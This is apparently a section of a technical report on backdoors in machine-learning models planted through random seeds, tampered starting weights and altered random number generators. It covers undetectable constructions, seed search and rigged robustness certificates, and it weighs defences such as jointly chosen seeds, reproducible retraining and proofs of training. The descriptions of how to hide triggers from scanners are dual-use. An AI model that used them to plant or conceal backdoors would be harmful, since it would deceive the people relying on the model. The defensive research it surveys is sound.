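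Someone who can choose the random seed but must use an honest generator has much less control. In the same example, an honest generator darkens 420 pictures on average, and the number typically varies by about 14. The best of a million seeds would darken about 490, or 58%, which is probably too small an imbalance to teach the model much. The strongest results are therefore about attacks on the starting weights by someone who controls the random numbers themselves.

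### A secret direction in the first layer

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, built a backdoor into a simple kind of model called random Fourier features. Its first layer is random and stays that way, since training never touches it. Each unit in that layer computes one feature of the input:

φ(x) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b))

Here x is the input as a list of d numbers, such as pixel values, and g is a list of d random weights. The expression ⟨g, x⟩ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, and b is a random shift between 0 and 1. Training sets only the weights w₁, w₂ and so on, one for each feature. The model assigns x to one of two classes, depending on whether w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … is positive or negative.

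Without a backdoor, the program draws every entry of g independently from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The attacker picks a secret list k, which will be the trigger, and then draws each g so that ⟨g, k⟩ is extremely close to a half-integer such as −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5. The attacker leaves the rest of the training unchanged.

To use the backdoor, the attacker adds k to the input, which adds ⟨g, k⟩ inside the cosine. Because of the factor 2π, adding a whole number there makes no difference, and adding a half-integer moves the cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign:

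cos(2π(⟨g, x + k⟩ + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b))

A model with two features and trained weights of 0.8 and 0.6 shows the effect on the answer.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨g, x⟩ + b, ordinary input | 0.10 | 0.70 | |
| Value of the feature | 0.81 | −0.31 | 0.46 |
| ⟨g, k⟩, added by the trigger | 1.5 | −0.5 | |
| Value of the feature with the trigger | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.46 |

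Every feature changes sign at once, so their weighted sum does too, whatever weights training chose. Even a training method designed to resist adversarial examples doesn't prevent this if it only sets these weights. The proof assumes that the sum is never extremely close to zero.

The attacker can confine the trigger to about d^(1/c) of the d input numbers, for any constant c they choose. For a 32-by-32-pixel image and c = 2, that is about 32 of the 1,024 pixels.

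The tampered weights look Gaussian because their pattern is visible along only one secret direction. Each g is a point in d-dimensional space, and along that direction the points lie in thin parallel layers, which is why cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". A secret with 100 nonzero entries has length 20 in this construction, so ⟨g, k⟩ has a standard deviation of about 20, while the layers are 1 apart. There are therefore dozens of layers, and the number of points in each follows a bell curve. Along a slightly different direction, the layers blur into the smooth curve that an untampered draw would give.

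An attacker wouldn't get these weights by choosing a seed for an unmodified generator. With the weights it produces and a secret fixed in advance, ⟨g, k⟩ falls within 0.05 of a half-integer about one time in ten. The probability that 100 features all do so is about 1 in 10^100, and a 32-bit seed has only about 4.3 billion possible values. The attacker has to replace the generator, or supply a file of tampered weights and claim they were drawn at random.

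### What "undetectable" means

Researchers often call a backdoor undetectable when a few existing scanners have missed it. Goldwasser and colleagues use the word in a stricter, cryptographic sense. Let h be a model from honest training and h̃ one from the attacker's version. A detector A looks at a model and outputs 1 if it thinks there is a backdoor. The backdoor is white-box undetectable if, for every efficient detector that sees the complete model,

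|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| ≤ ε(n)

where ε(n) shrinks faster than 1/n^c for every constant c as n grows. The number n, called the security parameter, stands for the size of the problem, and "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. In other words, the detector raises the alarm almost equally often for honest and backdoored models, even with every weight in view. In this construction it may have the training data as well. The same paper also has a backdoor based on digital signatures, which works in any model but is only guaranteed to hide from black-box tests.

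The proof works by turning a successful detector into a code-breaking tool. If a detector could tell the two kinds of model apart, it could also be used to tell honest lists g from tampered ones. Someone with a batch of either kind could use it as the first layer, train the remaining weights honestly and run the detector on the result. Earlier work in cryptography had shown that anyone who can tell the lists apart efficiently can also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

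Goldwasser and colleagues assume that at least one of two lattice problems is too hard for any efficient algorithm, even on a quantum computer. One is to estimate the length of the shortest step between grid points, and the other is to find a full set of short steps in independent directions. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, but cryptographers trust them enough to use them as the basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A scanner that could detect this backdoor would therefore also be a breakthrough in code-breaking.

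The guarantee describes what happens as n grows, but doesn't give a size at which a backdoor in a particular model becomes undetectable. It also covers only models with two classes and one hidden layer whose randomly drawn weights stay fixed. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume it may contain a backdoor. This is sensible advice, but for someone who can inspect the weights, the proof supports it only for these simple models.

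### A second construction and its first implementation

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a version for ReLU units, which are far more common in practice than cosines. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The first layer is again random, and the model's answer depends on whether the units' average output exceeds a threshold. The attacker draws the weights with slightly more variance along a secret direction that involves only a few input numbers. Pushing an input in that direction makes the values entering the units vary more from unit to unit, which raises the average output, possibly above the threshold.

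This backdoor can only change a classification from negative to positive. Its secrecy relies on a different assumption, that no efficient algorithm can find a planted clique. A planted clique is a modest group of points, all connected to each other, hidden in a large random network.

Part of the effect would occur without any tampering. If an ordinary input has length 1, adding a step of length 2 at right angles to it raises the average output of an untampered model of this kind from about 0.40 to 0.89, because the input becomes longer. If the attacker has doubled the variance along that direction, the average rises to about 1.20 instead. The backdoor matters only if the threshold lies between 0.89 and 1.20.

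*Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models* (van Harskamp, 2025), a master's thesis at Radboud University, implements both constructions for image classification and describes its implementations as the first practical ones. Part of the work was finding an efficient way to draw the tampered weights. Van Harskamp found no loss of accuracy in the backdoored models. The theory predicts this, because a drop in accuracy would be a way to detect the backdoor. The result shows that these models can be built and that they work, but accuracy is only one of many tests a detector might try.

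The cosine backdoor also gives its owner less power than it seems to. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that an outsider without the secret can efficiently make stronger adversarial examples for the same model than the backdoor provides. The attacker gains convenience, since one fixed step works on every input. The attacker can easily lose that advantage, because anyone who obtains an input both with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get the secret.

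### A backdoor that even unlimited computing power can't reliably find

Bogdanov and colleagues wanted a backdoor that gives its owner an advantage nobody else can match. Their models can have many layers, but the first must be a frozen random matrix that compresses n input numbers into a much smaller set of m numbers. The later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the model's inputs must be whole numbers, such as pixel values.

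The secret z is a pattern of +1 and −1, one for each input number. The attacker draws the first layer A so that the pattern nearly cancels out, which means that Az is almost zero. Then

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

and the rest of the network receives almost the same numbers with the pattern as without it. The model is blind to z. This is a different effect from turning a stop sign into "speed limit 80". It could matter in a system that compares images, such as one that checks a face against a stored photograph, where an attacker might want two different pictures to count as the same.

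An untampered random matrix usually has such patterns too, provided Az doesn't have to be too small. They are hard to find, but the attacker avoids the search by choosing the pattern first and the matrix second. The tampered matrix is therefore much like an ordinary one for which someone already knows a pattern. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that even a detector with unlimited computing power can tell the two apart with a probability at most about √(m/n) better than guessing, apart from logarithmic factors, a property they call statistical undetectability. In the earlier cosine model, by contrast, a detector with unlimited time could search for the secret.

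The strength of the backdoor is defined as the smallest distance an efficient outsider can achieve between the outputs for two different inputs, divided by the smallest distance the owner of the secret can achieve. A ratio above 1 means the owner has an advantage. The theorem, which again assumes that lattice problems are hard, guarantees a strength of roughly 2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)), where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch differences.

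The researchers demonstrated this on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a simple classifier using those lists reached about 89% accuracy. Accuracy fell to about 86.5% when the researchers greyed the pictures to fit the pattern within the range of pixel values. They added an enlarged version of the pattern to a picture of an ankle boot. The list for the altered picture was much closer to the original's list than the list for another ankle boot was.

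The theorem guarantees little for a network of this size, though. The first layer compresses 784 pixels into 256 numbers, so √(m/n) is 0.57, which is a weak limit on what a detector could achieve. The guaranteed strength, ignoring constants, is at most 0.02. With 28 numbers instead of 256, the same formulas would give a detector limit of 0.19 and a strength of about 1.8 million divided by β. But β can grow by a factor of 100 with each layer at the standard setting of the units used, so a few layers could make even that strength very small. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact distance between honest and tampered models for future work.

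They measured the strength separately, on single layers with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs. With the secret pattern, the size of Az was around 10^−10. The best of three search methods without the secret pattern got it down to between 0.03 and 0.13, hundreds of millions of times larger. At this strength the statistical guarantee no longer holds, and they only conjecture that no efficient test would detect the tampering. One standard test of whether numbers follow a bell curve found nothing unusual in any row of a tampered matrix. This is weak evidence for the conjecture, because the test isn't designed to detect a particular signed sum near zero.

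A trainer could also use the secret honestly, to prove that they trained the model, because nobody else could produce a pattern that cancels so well.

### Modern networks

Most image classifiers in use have no frozen random layer. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) adapts the ReLU idea to two ordinary designs, the convolutional network ResNet18 and the Vision Transformer. The attack changes the weights after training instead of using a random seed, but it tests how far the mathematics of a hidden direction applies to these networks.

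A trained network already has internal directions that separate one class from another, such as ships from trucks. Eggen and colleagues find such a direction near the output, amplify the weights along it and fold the change into the last layer, so the network's design stays the same. They then compute a faint disturbance that pushes an input picture along the amplified direction. Across 16 combinations of model and classes, using everyday photographs and three sets of medical images, the attack's success rate ranged from 85% to 100%. The table gives six of the results.

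| Model and attack | Trigger on the clean model | Trigger on the backdoored model | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, basophil to eosinophil (blood cells) | 19% | 96% | 98%, 98% |
| ResNet18, ship to truck | 33% | 93% | 94%, 91% |
| ResNet18, background to debris (tissue) | 53% | 85% | 93%, 84% |
| Transformer, basophil to eosinophil | 0% | 89% | 99%, 99% |
| Transformer, car to truck | 91% | 95% | 95%, 94% |
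| Transformer, lymphocytes to debris (tissue) | 28% | 87% | 94%, 91% |

Eggen and colleagues describe the loss of clean accuracy as negligible. That is true for the blood cells, but not where accuracy fell from 93% to 84%. In the car-to-truck case, the disturbance already fools the clean model, and the backdoor adds hardly anything to its effect. The comparison also favours the backdoor, because they optimised each disturbance on the backdoored model and then tried it on the clean one. A disturbance optimised on the clean model might fool that model more often.

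Neural Cleanse, a scanner designed to reconstruct triggers, detected none of the 16 backdoors. Eggen and colleagues report that none of the defences they tried neutralised the attack without making the model unusable, though two of their results came close. Limiting the size of the largest weights in a ResNet18 cut the attack's success rate from 88% to 35% on one pair of tissue classes, where the clean model's rate was 27%, and from 90% to 54% on a pair of blood-cell classes, where the clean model's rate was 49%. Clean accuracy dropped by only 3 points and 1 point, respectively.

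For these networks, undetectability is a conjecture. The earlier proofs compare the tampered weights with a Gaussian distribution, but nobody has a mathematical description of the weights that ordinary training produces. The conjecture also assumes that the inspector has no clean model for comparison and can't train one. In another 2026 paper, Choudhary and colleagues offer a proof for trained image classifiers. Eggen and colleagues object that the proof's "clean" reference is a trained model with random noise added to its weights, which an honest supplier wouldn't normally deliver.

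### Small convolutional networks with 8-bit weights

Unlike the models in the proofs, the model in a device like the traffic-sign camera usually has a convolutional first layer, which slides small filters across the image. A typical filter for a grey image has 3 by 3 weights. A secret direction among nine numbers would be easy to find by searching, since the lattice problems become hard only in many dimensions. A convolutional first layer also often outputs more numbers than it receives, while the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues needs a first layer that outputs fewer.

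Training normally changes the first layer as well. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the cosine backdoor could survive this, but a rough calculation suggests that it is fragile. If a change in the weights shifts ⟨g, k⟩ from its half-integer value by a random error with standard deviation σ, the reversed features shrink on average to e^(−2π²σ²) of their proper size. For a secret with 100 nonzero entries, moving each weight at random by 0.025, a fortieth of its typical size, makes σ about 0.5, which leaves less than 1% of the effect. The BadNets backdoor for US traffic signs could partly survive retraining on Swedish signs because its trigger neurons stayed inactive. The cosine backdoor has no inactive part, since every feature that recognises ordinary inputs also carries it.

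Goldwasser and colleagues show how to make any network immune to further training. They run three copies of it and take a majority vote, so slightly changing any single weight has no effect and the training program has no signal for adjusting the weights. This would increase the size of the traffic-sign camera's model from 36.8 KB to about 110 KB. An engineer would probably notice the increase, and would certainly wonder why retraining changed nothing.

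Quantisation disturbs the weights too. Suppose a converter stores Gaussian weights between −4 and 4 as 8-bit integers. Rounding then adds a typical error of 0.009 to each weight, which makes σ about 0.18 for the same secret. The reversed features keep about half their size, so the trigger might still flip high-confidence answers. The backdoor disappears with 4 bits, or with 8 bits if the secret has 1,000 nonzero entries instead of 100. Spreading the secret over more inputs therefore hides it better but makes it easier to destroy by accident.

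The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues depends on an even finer cancellation. By the same estimate, 8-bit rounding would raise Az in their single-layer tests from around 10^−10 to between 0.03 and 0.05. People without the secret reached 0.03 to 0.13, so the secret's advantage would shrink from a factor of hundreds of millions to at most three. An attacker who knew the converter's step size could choose weights that still cancel after rounding, but the proofs are for exact Gaussian weights and wouldn't automatically cover these.

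The backdoor of Eggen and colleagues is more likely to survive on a device, because it strengthens a direction that the model needs anyway. When they added random noise to all the weights until clean accuracy had dropped by 5%, the backdoor's success rate stayed between 55% and 100%. Rounding to 8 bits usually disturbs the weights less than that. Further training is a greater threat, and they accept that enough of it would remove the backdoor. Even their smaller network, ResNet18, has several hundred times as many parameters as the traffic-sign model, so the result may not hold for that model.

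A designer who is short of flash memory might choose a frozen random first layer, because the chip could regenerate the layer from a seed at each startup instead of storing its weights. This would also keep out the tampered weights, which a short seed can't encode, unless the attacker tampered with the generator on the chip.

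## Why the origin of a training seed is hard to verify

A short random seed can't encode tampered weights, so a supplier could reassure a buyer by publishing the seed and naming a standard generator. The buyer would then run a copy of that generator and check that it produces the same initial weights. But the supplier may have trained the delivered model from a different seed, or chosen this one because of the model it leads to. The generator may also be faulty, and matching weights don't rule that out if both sides downloaded the same tampered library.

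A supplier who publishes the random numbers without a seed offers much weaker evidence. Goldwasser and colleagues prove, again assuming that lattice problems are hard, that their cosine backdoor stays hidden even when the attacker reveals every random number used in training.

### Choosing a seed by search

Doran's two digit recognisers made different mistakes because their random numbers differed. A dishonest supplier can exploit this by training many models honestly and delivering one that happens to have a useful flaw. As an invented example, suppose that one seed in 10,000 produces a sign recogniser that reads stop signs with a certain sticker as "speed limit 80", and that a model this small trains in two minutes. The supplier would need 10,000 attempts on average, which would take about 14 days on one machine or about a day on fourteen. The supplier could shorten the search by trying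 100 different stickers on each model and keeping whichever works. If each sticker had an independent chance of one in 10,000, about 100 models would be enough on average, and one machine could train them in under three and a half hours.

The data, labels, code and generator would all be genuine. A buyer who retrained the model from the published seed would get exactly the same model, including the flaw. But the search can only find flaws that honest training sometimes produces. Many of these probably come from the data, as Tao and colleagues' natural triggers suggest, so changing the seed may alter them less than the supplier wants.

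Insisting on a conventional seed such as 0 or 42 doesn't prevent the search. The supplier can vary other equally innocent-looking choices, such as the batch size, the size of each weight adjustment, the number of passes through the data and the width of a layer. Ten plausible values for each give 10,000 combinations.

*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) points out that a trainer who picks the seed can bias a model even while proving that every step of training was correct. The paper proposes proving instead that the finished model is close to the mathematically best one. If all seeds lead to nearly the same model, searching through them gains the trainer little. The method covers only convex problems, in which training can't get stuck in a second-best solution, so it doesn't cover neural networks. It also wouldn't help against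 the cosine backdoor if the check took the tampered first layer as given, because the attacker trains the remaining weights honestly.

### Generators and default seeds in common libraries

If a supplier doesn't set a seed, the software sets one. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) compares how the main machine learning libraries generate random numbers and where their default seeds come from.

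| Library | Default generator | Seed if the user sets none |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | MT19937 on ordinary processors, Philox on graphics processors | operating system's random source, but the clock on 32-bit Windows |
| TensorFlow | Philox | operating system's random source |
| Keras, TensorFlow version | TensorFlow's | a number from 1 to a billion |
| Keras, general version | that of the framework beneath it | the fixed text "global_seed" |
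| JAX | ThreeFry | none, the user must supply one |
| NumPy and scikit-learn | PCG64 | operating system's random source |

If the entry for the general version of Keras is right, everyone who relies on its default starts from the same seed. That makes a run easy to repeat, but it also lets an attacker predict the random numbers.

A seed taken from the clock is not much harder to guess. Prabhu and colleagues give an example from TensorFlow Federated, a tool that lets many devices train one model without sharing their data. The server adds random noise to the shared updates to hide what each device contributed, and it seeds that noise from its clock. A participant who knows the server's start time to within 10 seconds has only 10 million possible seeds to try, one for each microsecond. That is about 23 bits of uncertainty, few enough to search offline. With the right seed, the participant can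 subtract the noise and may be able to reconstruct other people's data.

Guessing this seed breaks privacy but doesn't plant a backdoor. Prabhu and colleagues' classification of attacks lists backdoors only for attackers who control the framework or a library it depends on. For attackers who control just the seed, it lists worse performance, loss of privacy and unfairness. Seed search is a partial exception, because someone with no control over the generator can use it to select a flaw that already occurs by chance.

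As far as Prabhu and colleagues know, none of these libraries runs a full set of statistical tests on its generators. Their developers mostly check that a seed gives the same output every time and that the output is what the algorithm should produce. These checks don't show whether the numbers stay unbiased while a training program runs, or on different hardware.

To fill the gap, Prabhu and colleagues built RNGGuard, which they tested on PyTorch. It searches the source code for every function that depends on random numbers and replaces the insecure ones in memory when a program starts. In static mode, it enforces rules such as seeding from the operating system, and in dynamic mode, it runs statistical tests on the numbers as the program draws them. When the researchers altered a function so that it drew starting weights from a flat distribution instead of a bell curve, RNGGuard detected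 the change.

One training pass through CIFAR-10 with a small image classifier took 15 seconds without RNGGuard, 22 seconds in static mode (47% more) and 132 seconds in dynamic mode. When training added noise for privacy, static mode increased the time by 16.5% and dynamic mode by 650%. Testing only every tenth sequence while training continued in parallel reduced the time for a run with privacy noise to 108 seconds, compared with 55 seconds without RNGGuard.

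The dynamic tests use samples of only 100 numbers and warn when a result is so extreme that it would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. A generator that works properly will set off about 100 false warnings in 10,000 tests, and a slight bias can easily go unnoticed in so small a sample. Static mode takes fresh seeds from the operating system wherever the program hasn't specified a generator, so a buyer who wants to repeat the training would need the supplier to have recorded every seed.

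### A generator that falsifies a safety certificate

Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, showed what a tampered generator can do without changing the model at all. Their target was randomised smoothing, a method that adds random noise to many copies of an input and counts the model's answers. From the counts, it calculates a radius within which no change to the input should alter the answer:

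R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is the share of copies that get the most common answer, p_B is the share that get the next most common, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on a bell curve. With σ = 0.25, shares of 90% and 10% give a radius of 0.32. If biased noise changes the shares to 99.9% and 0.1%, the radius becomes 0.77, and the model appears more than twice as robust as it is.

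Dahiya and colleagues altered a few bits of the numbers from NumPy's default generator, so that the noise became lopsided or took extreme values more or less often than it should. When they used this noise to certify 500 CIFAR-10 images, the strongest version of the attack overstated one radius by a factor of 81, and more than doubled the radius for 18% of the images whose classification hadn't changed. Earlier research on larger photographs found adversarial examples for 53% of inputs when searching out to twice the true radius, so an overstated radius can include inputs that fool the model.

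Dahiya and colleagues applied NIST's 15 tests for random bits to a million bits at a time, and three of the tests caught every tampered generator. The two subtlest mostly passed until the sample exceeded about 100,000 bits, although NIST's recommended minimum for those three tests is 100. One of the two could overstate a radius sixfold, yet it also passed a standard test of whether 5,000 numbers follow a bell curve. Failing the NIST tests doesn't prove tampering either, since MT19937, the untampered generator that PyTorch uses on ordinary processors, failed nearly all of them.

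Attackers have tampered with random number generators before. Dahiya and colleagues give the example of Dual EC DRBG, a generator that the US National Security Agency pushed into an official standard in the 2000s. Cryptographers had raised doubts about it by 2005, but the security company RSA still made it the default in one of its libraries. Documents leaked in 2013 confirmed that the agency ran a secret programme to weaken encryption standards.

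A buyer who knows the seed can check the generator's output directly instead of relying on statistical tests. A standard generator is deterministic, so an independently written version should produce exactly the same sequence from the same seed, and comparing the two will reveal even a single altered bit. The buyer also has to compare the code that converts those bits into normally distributed numbers, because it could introduce a bias even if the generator is correct. These comparisons show only which numbers the seed should produce. To find out whether the supplier trained with those numbers, the buyer has to check the training itself.

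### Agreeing on a seed

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest ways to prevent the trainer from choosing the random numbers. The buyer could supply them, or several servers could generate them together, which works as long as at least one server is honest. The trainer could also generate them and prove that the draw was fair. But if the buyer alone chooses the numbers, a buyer with the same data and code as the trainer could also search for a bad seed and then blame the supplier.

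Two parties who don't trust each other can choose a seed together by a kind of coin toss. Suppose the seed is a number from 0 to 999, though a real one would be far larger. The supplier secretly picks 417, adds a long random string to it, and sends the buyer a hash of the result. A hash is a short code that is easy to compute from some data but practically impossible to reverse. Without the random string, the buyer could hash all 1,000 numbers and see which one matched. The buyer then announces 850. The supplier reveals 417 and the string, and the buyer checks them against the hash. The seed is the last three digits of the sum:

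(417 + 850) mod 1000 = 267

The supplier couldn't change 417 after hearing 850, and the buyer picked 850 without knowing 417. If either of them chose at random, the seed is random.

The supplier learns the result first, so it could refuse to reveal 417, or claim that the computer crashed and ask for another toss. Each repeat gives the supplier another chance to get a seed it wants, so the buyer should treat a refusal as a failed test. Both sides also need to fix the data, code and settings before the toss. Otherwise, the supplier can keep the agreed seed and search through batch sizes instead.

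A public source of randomness, such as a lottery draw, can supply the seed without an exchange of messages, provided the parties name the draw in advance. A source that publishes a new number every minute produces about 10,000 in a week, and a supplier who may choose the minute afterwards can still search those numbers for a seed that suits them. A supplier can also commit to a seed before training starts, and *Tools for verifying neural models' training data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) includes a way to make such a commitment verifiable. This prevents the supplier from switching seeds later, but a private search before the commitment would leave no trace unless the seed also depends on something outside the supplier's control.

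Goldwasser and colleagues see a more serious limit, which is that a fair seed helps only a buyer who knows exactly what training to order and needs just computing power. Many buyers also pay for expertise, so the supplier designs the training and chooses far more than the seed.

### Retraining from the seed

Once both sides have agreed on everything, the buyer can repeat the training and compare the weights, but they may differ even if the supplier was honest. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained models on three types of graphics processor with the same seed, software version and data order, and the weights still diverged.

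Because of rounding, training from the same seed can produce different weights on different hardware. A computer that keeps four significant digits would calculate 1000 + 0.4 as 1000, and adding another 0.4 would again give 1000. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 would round to 1001. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and each type of processor splits them differently. The tiny differences in the results compound over thousands of training steps. The resulting models can have similar accuracy but give quite different answers on individual inputs, so a buyer who retrains from the stated seed and gets different weights can't tell whether rounding or fraud is the cause.

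Srivastava and colleagues got runs on the same type of processor to repeat exactly after they switched on the software's deterministic settings and replaced one random function that gave varying results from a fixed seed. A buyer can therefore rent the type of processor the supplier used and repeat the training. This is probably the best check for small embedded models, because they cost little to train twice, but the supplier has to hand over the training data.

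For larger models, Srivastava and colleagues found a way to get identical weights on different processors. The trainer calculates with extra digits and rounds after each layer, which removes most of the differences. Occasionally a value falls so close to a rounding boundary that processors would round it differently, so the trainer records the direction for such values and the auditor copies it. Both sides also store hashes of the weights at regular checkpoints. If the final hashes differ, they can find the first disagreement by repeatedly halving the interval, which takes ten comparisons for 1,024 checkpoints. A judge then repeats only that short stretch of training. The method is "optimistic" because nobody repeats the training unless the client becomes suspicious.

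The weights matched exactly for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. For the language model, the record of rounding directions took up 20 MB per step, less than a hundredth of the 2.78 GB needed to save the weights. For the image classifier, it took up 96 MB per step, about as much as the weights themselves, so the record for the full run of roughly 78,000 steps would take up 7.5 TB. The auditor needed only about 25 of the recorded directions at each step.

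The trainer could misuse these records. With 20 values near a rounding boundary, the trainer could choose among about a million slightly different models that would all pass the audit. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this gives the trainer too little control to plant a chosen backdoor. They found that rounding changes a model much less than reordering the data does, but they leave a full analysis for future work. The audit also starts from random numbers that the trainer supplies, so it can't show how the trainer chose the seed.

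### Checking a record of the training

Under an older proposal, proof-of-learning, the trainer saves the weights at intervals and the verifier recomputes some steps between them. The verifier has to tolerate small mismatches caused by rounding, and Srivastava and colleagues cite several papers that used this tolerance to forge records. Checking only some steps adds another weakness if a forger can predict or influence which ones the verifier chooses.

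Choi and colleagues check the saved weights for statistical signs that the model learned from the declared data in the declared order. Their test relies on a model's tendency to briefly fit the most recent training examples better than others. It withstands several of the known forgeries, but Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, found that it often misses undeclared extra data, which is what a supplier would add to poison a model.

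Liu and Sharma's system records a fingerprint of the weights and data at every update. During training, it replays about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, on the trainer's own processors, so differences between hardware types don't interfere. On a language model with 2.02 billion parameters, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. In tests on a smaller model, it almost always caught undeclared data in amounts large enough for known poisoning attacks.

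If k updates are false and the system replays each update with probability 1%, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99^k

The chance of detection is 1% for a single false update, 63% for 100 and 99% for 460. A poisoned batch used only once would usually escape, but small image models normally go through their data many times, which makes detection more likely. If the supplier declares the poison as part of the training set, it passes the check, and the buyer then has to find it in the data. The practical version also relies on a scrambled program that runs on the trainer's machine, which the trainer supposedly can't imitate or alter. The verifier must already have the starting weights, so a seed found by search would pass here as well.

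### Proofs that keep the data secret

Many suppliers won't show anyone their data. A zero-knowledge proof lets them convince a buyer that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. The supplier first publishes hashes or similar codes, called commitments, that fix the data and the model. *ZKBoost* (2026), which covers models built from decision trees, calls a proof of training sound if a supplier can produce it only by knowing a data set from which the stated algorithm yields the committed model. The definition doesn't require the data to be clean. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) lists what its proof rules out, including swapped examples, skipped or reordered updates and altered settings. Such a proof would block an attack through data ordering if the buyer had approved the order beforehand.

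*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer from a finished model, because training is long and random and each step depends on the last. The table lists some published figures. The times for VeriLoRA and VFT, two systems for adapting large language models, come from Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The time for zkDL comes from *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025).

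| System | What the trainer proves | Parameters | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | one training step | 10 million | 15 or 22 minutes |
| zkDL | one training step | 10 million | under 1 second |
| VFT | one fine-tuning step | not reported | 17 to 31 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | one fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | the finished model's score | 1.1 to 13 billion | 41 to 131 seconds |

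The systems ran on different hardware with different settings, so their times are only roughly comparable. Kaizen, from *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), takes 22 minutes for a batch of 16 pictures according to Srivastava and colleagues, and about 15 minutes according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). VeriLoRA takes about a thousand times as long as the training step it proves, even though it covers only fine-tuning in which most weights stay fixed.

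Proofs of training look more practical for embedded models because the models are small. One pass through 39,209 sign photographs in batches of 64 takes 613 steps, so 30 passes take about 18,400. zkDL takes at most a second to prove each step for a network 500 times larger than the sign recogniser. At that speed, the proofs would take about five hours. Kaizen uses batches of 16 and takes 15 minutes per step, so its proofs would take more than two years.

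Liang and colleagues prove a model's test score instead of its training. The trainer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test inputs, and the trainer proves the model's score on them. The times they report cover the main operations, not yet a complete proof. Because the trainer commits first, it can't tune the model to the test, but a backdoored model would still pass unless the auditor happened to include the trigger. The proof also gives no information about the seed.

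Existing proofs of training also verify a slightly different calculation from the one the processor performed, because they use whole-number arithmetic in place of floating-point, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026). The paper proposes checking the original calculation by sampling. Before training, the trainer would publish a combined hash of the model's design, data and starting weights, and would then prove that the run began from them. The researchers estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a very large language model, mostly to make its calculations exactly repeatable. They expect a working prototype to take about three years. Committing to the starting weights in advance also doesn't show that the trainer drew them fairly.

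Some processors can run a program in a sealed area and sign a statement of what they ran. This is faster than any of these proofs, but the buyer has to trust the chip maker, and Srivastava and colleagues warn that the guarantees fail if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one processor.

### Seed examples and starting weights

A buyer can check random numbers by recomputing them from a seed, but can't check a photograph that way. The usual check is a hash, which shows whether a file has changed since somebody computed the hash. It would show, for instance, whether the traffic-sign camera learned from 39,166 or 39,209 pictures, but not whether the pictures were originally clean. If someone put yellow squares on a few of them before computing the hash, every later copy will still match it. Signed software has the same limit. Prabhu and colleagues note that signing code doesn't fix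 flaws that were already in it.

A supplier can also search through seed examples, as it might search through random seeds. A supplier with 300 genuine photographs of the 20 km/h sign that needs only 210 can choose them in more than 10⁷⁰ ways, and some choices will produce a more useful flaw than others. A joint coin toss stops the supplier from choosing. The supplier commits to all 300 photographs, and the agreed seed then determines which 210 go into the training set. Any poisoned photographs among the 300 can still end up in the training set.

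When starting weights come from another model, the buyer also has to check how that model was trained. The US sign model that Gu and colleagues backdoored could have had a correct checksum, and verifying it wouldn't have kept the backdoor out of the Swedish model. A flawless proof of the Swedish training wouldn't have helped either, because it would have started from the US weights. The buyer would need the data, seed and settings for the US model and for any earlier model it was trained from. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues begin with the first stage of training because later stages can't be verified if the first one can't.

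For a small model, the buyer can break this chain by requiring that training start from fresh random weights with a jointly chosen seed. The model may be less accurate because it doesn't build on what the earlier one learned. The buyer still has to inspect the training data, but no longer has to investigate a model that somebody else trained years ago.

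## Backdoors added by conversion, compilers and hardware

Someone who controls the converter, the compiler or the chip can add a backdoor to a model that passed all of a buyer's checks on the data, the seed and the training. Those checks cover a file of floating-point weights, which the traffic-sign camera never uses directly. A converter rounds the weights, a compiler turns the network into machine code, and the chip fetches the numbers from memory and multiplies them.

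### Rounding

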